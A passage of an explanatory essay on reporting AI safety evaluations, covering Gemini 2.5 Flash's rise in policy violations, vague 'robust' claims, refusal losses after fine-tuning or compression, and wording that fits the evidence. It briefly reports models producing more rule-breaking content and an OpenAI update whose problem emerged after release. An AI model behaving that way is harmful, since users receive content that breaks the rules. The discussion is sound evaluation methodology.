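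Readers could not have inferred this decline from knowledge scores, which moved in different directions and do not measure violations. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 60.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 82.8% for the final 2.5 version, partly because the new model could reason before answering. The score on SimpleQA, which tests recall of short facts, fell from 29.9% to 26.9%.

Google attributes the losses to its work on instruction following, and says its new models are more willing to engage with requests that older models may have wrongly refused. Staff who read the answers flagged by the automated tests found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or less serious violations. The less serious violations were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction. A model that takes such requests more literally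 will write more of what the user asked for, including some content that breaks the rules.

That is plausible, but the card doesn't show how much of the increase came from closer instruction following. Google changed many other things between the two models and did not compare versions that differed only in instruction following. False alarms could explain the increase only if they were more common with the new model. This could happen if the new model wrote fiction that the old one refused to write and the automated test mistook some of it for real hatred. Reading only flagged answers also can't reveal violations that the automated test missed.

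A separate team at Google also tested the model on prompts the developers had not seen, and found its content safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is reassuring because the developers couldn't have trained the model to pass those prompts. But the card gives no figures for these tests, so readers can't check how similar the two models were.

The table also omits the starting rates and the number of prompts. Google describes the figures as absolute changes, which presumably means percentage points. An increase of 8.7 points would make violations in text answers more than five times as common if the old model's rate was 2%, but less than a third more common if it was 30%. Without the number of prompts, a reader can't tell how much of the increase from the preview to the final version might be chance.

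Google did not test Gemini 2.5 Flash for the most severe risks. It relied on tests of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not reached any of the capability levels that Google considers critical, and reasoned that a less capable model was unlikely to reach them. This reasoning is sound for what a model is able to do, but it wouldn't work for refusals, because a less capable model can easily refuse fewer harmful requests than a more capable one.

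The model card is much more informative than Google's summary of the whole family. The card shows that the final version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had more violations than its predecessor on all three automated safety tests. The summary, in the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the models as maintaining "robust" safety metrics while becoming much more helpful. That description is hard to call false, because "robust" has no fixed threshold, but it gives readers no reason to suspect that violations had increased.

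Google has since started checking for unjustified refusals as well as violations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports 3.9% fewer violations than Gemini 3 Flash in text, 2.6% fewer across languages and no change for images. Unjustified refusals changed by 0.8%, which Google treats as minor. The table still gives only changes, not the rates themselves.

The two developers in the 2025 cases differed in when they could act. Google knew about the rise before the final release, could read the answers behind it, and decided that the gain in usefulness was worth it. Outsiders can dispute that decision because they know the rise occurred. OpenAI had no such figure to weigh against its users' approval, and it learned how serious the problem was only after the update had reached everyone. A developer that measures a decline may not fix it, but it has to decide whether to accept it.

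### When a narrow test is enough

Most researchers who publish on language models have far fewer resources than OpenAI or Google. Suppose a small group invents a better way to find passages in long documents and tests it with an unmodified open-weight model. The claim that the method finds the right passage more often doesn't depend on whether the model refuses to write fraudulent messages. Testing refusals would require two sets of requests, a judge model, and people to check the judge's labels.

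A careless safety test can also do more harm than no test, as Paramkusham's miscounted refusals show. If journals required a safety test in every paper, many researchers would probably run a quick one outside their expertise, and readers would have to work out which results to believe. A paper on retrieval or memory can therefore reasonably leave refusals out, as long as its claims, including those in the title and abstract, are narrow ones like "finds more relevant passages" rather than broad ones like "makes language models more reliable."

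The case for a minimum safety check is much stronger when researchers change a model's weights and release the result. Fine-tuning on harmless data and ordinary compression have both made some models refuse far fewer harmful requests, with no such loss in others, so nobody can predict the outcome from the method alone. The researchers already have the original model, the changed one and a working test program. If they don't compare the two models, everyone who downloads the new one has to run the comparison themselves or go without it.

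The check need not be large. In the invented comparison from the previous section, the knowledge test had 12,000 questions. Adding 400 harmful requests, 400 harmless ones and IFEval's 541 prompts would increase the number of prompts by about 11%, although each written answer takes more computation than a single letter. If 7% of refusal decisions change between versions, Singh's formula gives the smallest limit on the loss that 400 harmful requests can reasonably test:

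m = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(0.07 / 400) ≈ 0.033

A check of this size could support a claim that refusals fell by less than about 3.3 points, but not that they fell by less than 1 point. It would still serve the main purpose of a minimum check, which is to detect large losses like the 62-point fall that Kadadekar found in one compressed version of Llama 3.2 1B.

Changed weights are a convenient trigger for such a check because researchers always know when they have changed them, but this trigger would miss some cases. The Bloomberg study found that retrieval can make a model less safe without changing its weights, and a new system prompt can also alter refusals. Researchers publishing a search method can leave these effects to later work, but a company that puts the method into a product can't, because its customers will use the whole system.

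The case is harder when researchers change a model's weights but release only the method. If they present the method as a way for others to improve chat models, testing refusals is worth the small effort, since any loss of refusals could recur in every model that others make with it. If they changed the weights only to study how a model stores facts, they probably need only state that they did not test refusals.

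### Wording that fits the evidence

Developers can avoid most misleading claims by naming the test and the comparison, as MLCommons does for AILuminate. MLCommons explains that a good grade indicates risk no higher than that of a reference set of available models, within the hazards tested, and doesn't mean a system is free of risk. Such a grade can help a buyer compare products, but it doesn't show how often a system will fail. An unchanged system could also lose its grade if the reference models improved.

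Words such as "lossless", "robust" and "safe" leave out which test was run and what the result was compared with. The table gives wording that different kinds of evidence can support. Where a number is needed, it uses the invented figures from the previous section.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Higher accuracy on a knowledge test, with the same prompts and grading for both versions | "The new version answers more questions correctly on this test." |
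| A developer's statement that it tested the model, without results | "The developer reports that it tested the model." |
| A refusal rate for the new version only | "The new version refused 91% of these 400 harmful requests." |
| A refusal rate for a product with its filters switched on | "The product refused or blocked this share of these requests on this date." |
| The same harmful requests for both versions, with no significant difference | "We did not detect a change in refusals on this test." |
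| The same harmful requests for both versions, with the upper confidence limit on the loss below a 2-point margin set in advance | "We found no loss of refusals larger than 2 points on this test." |
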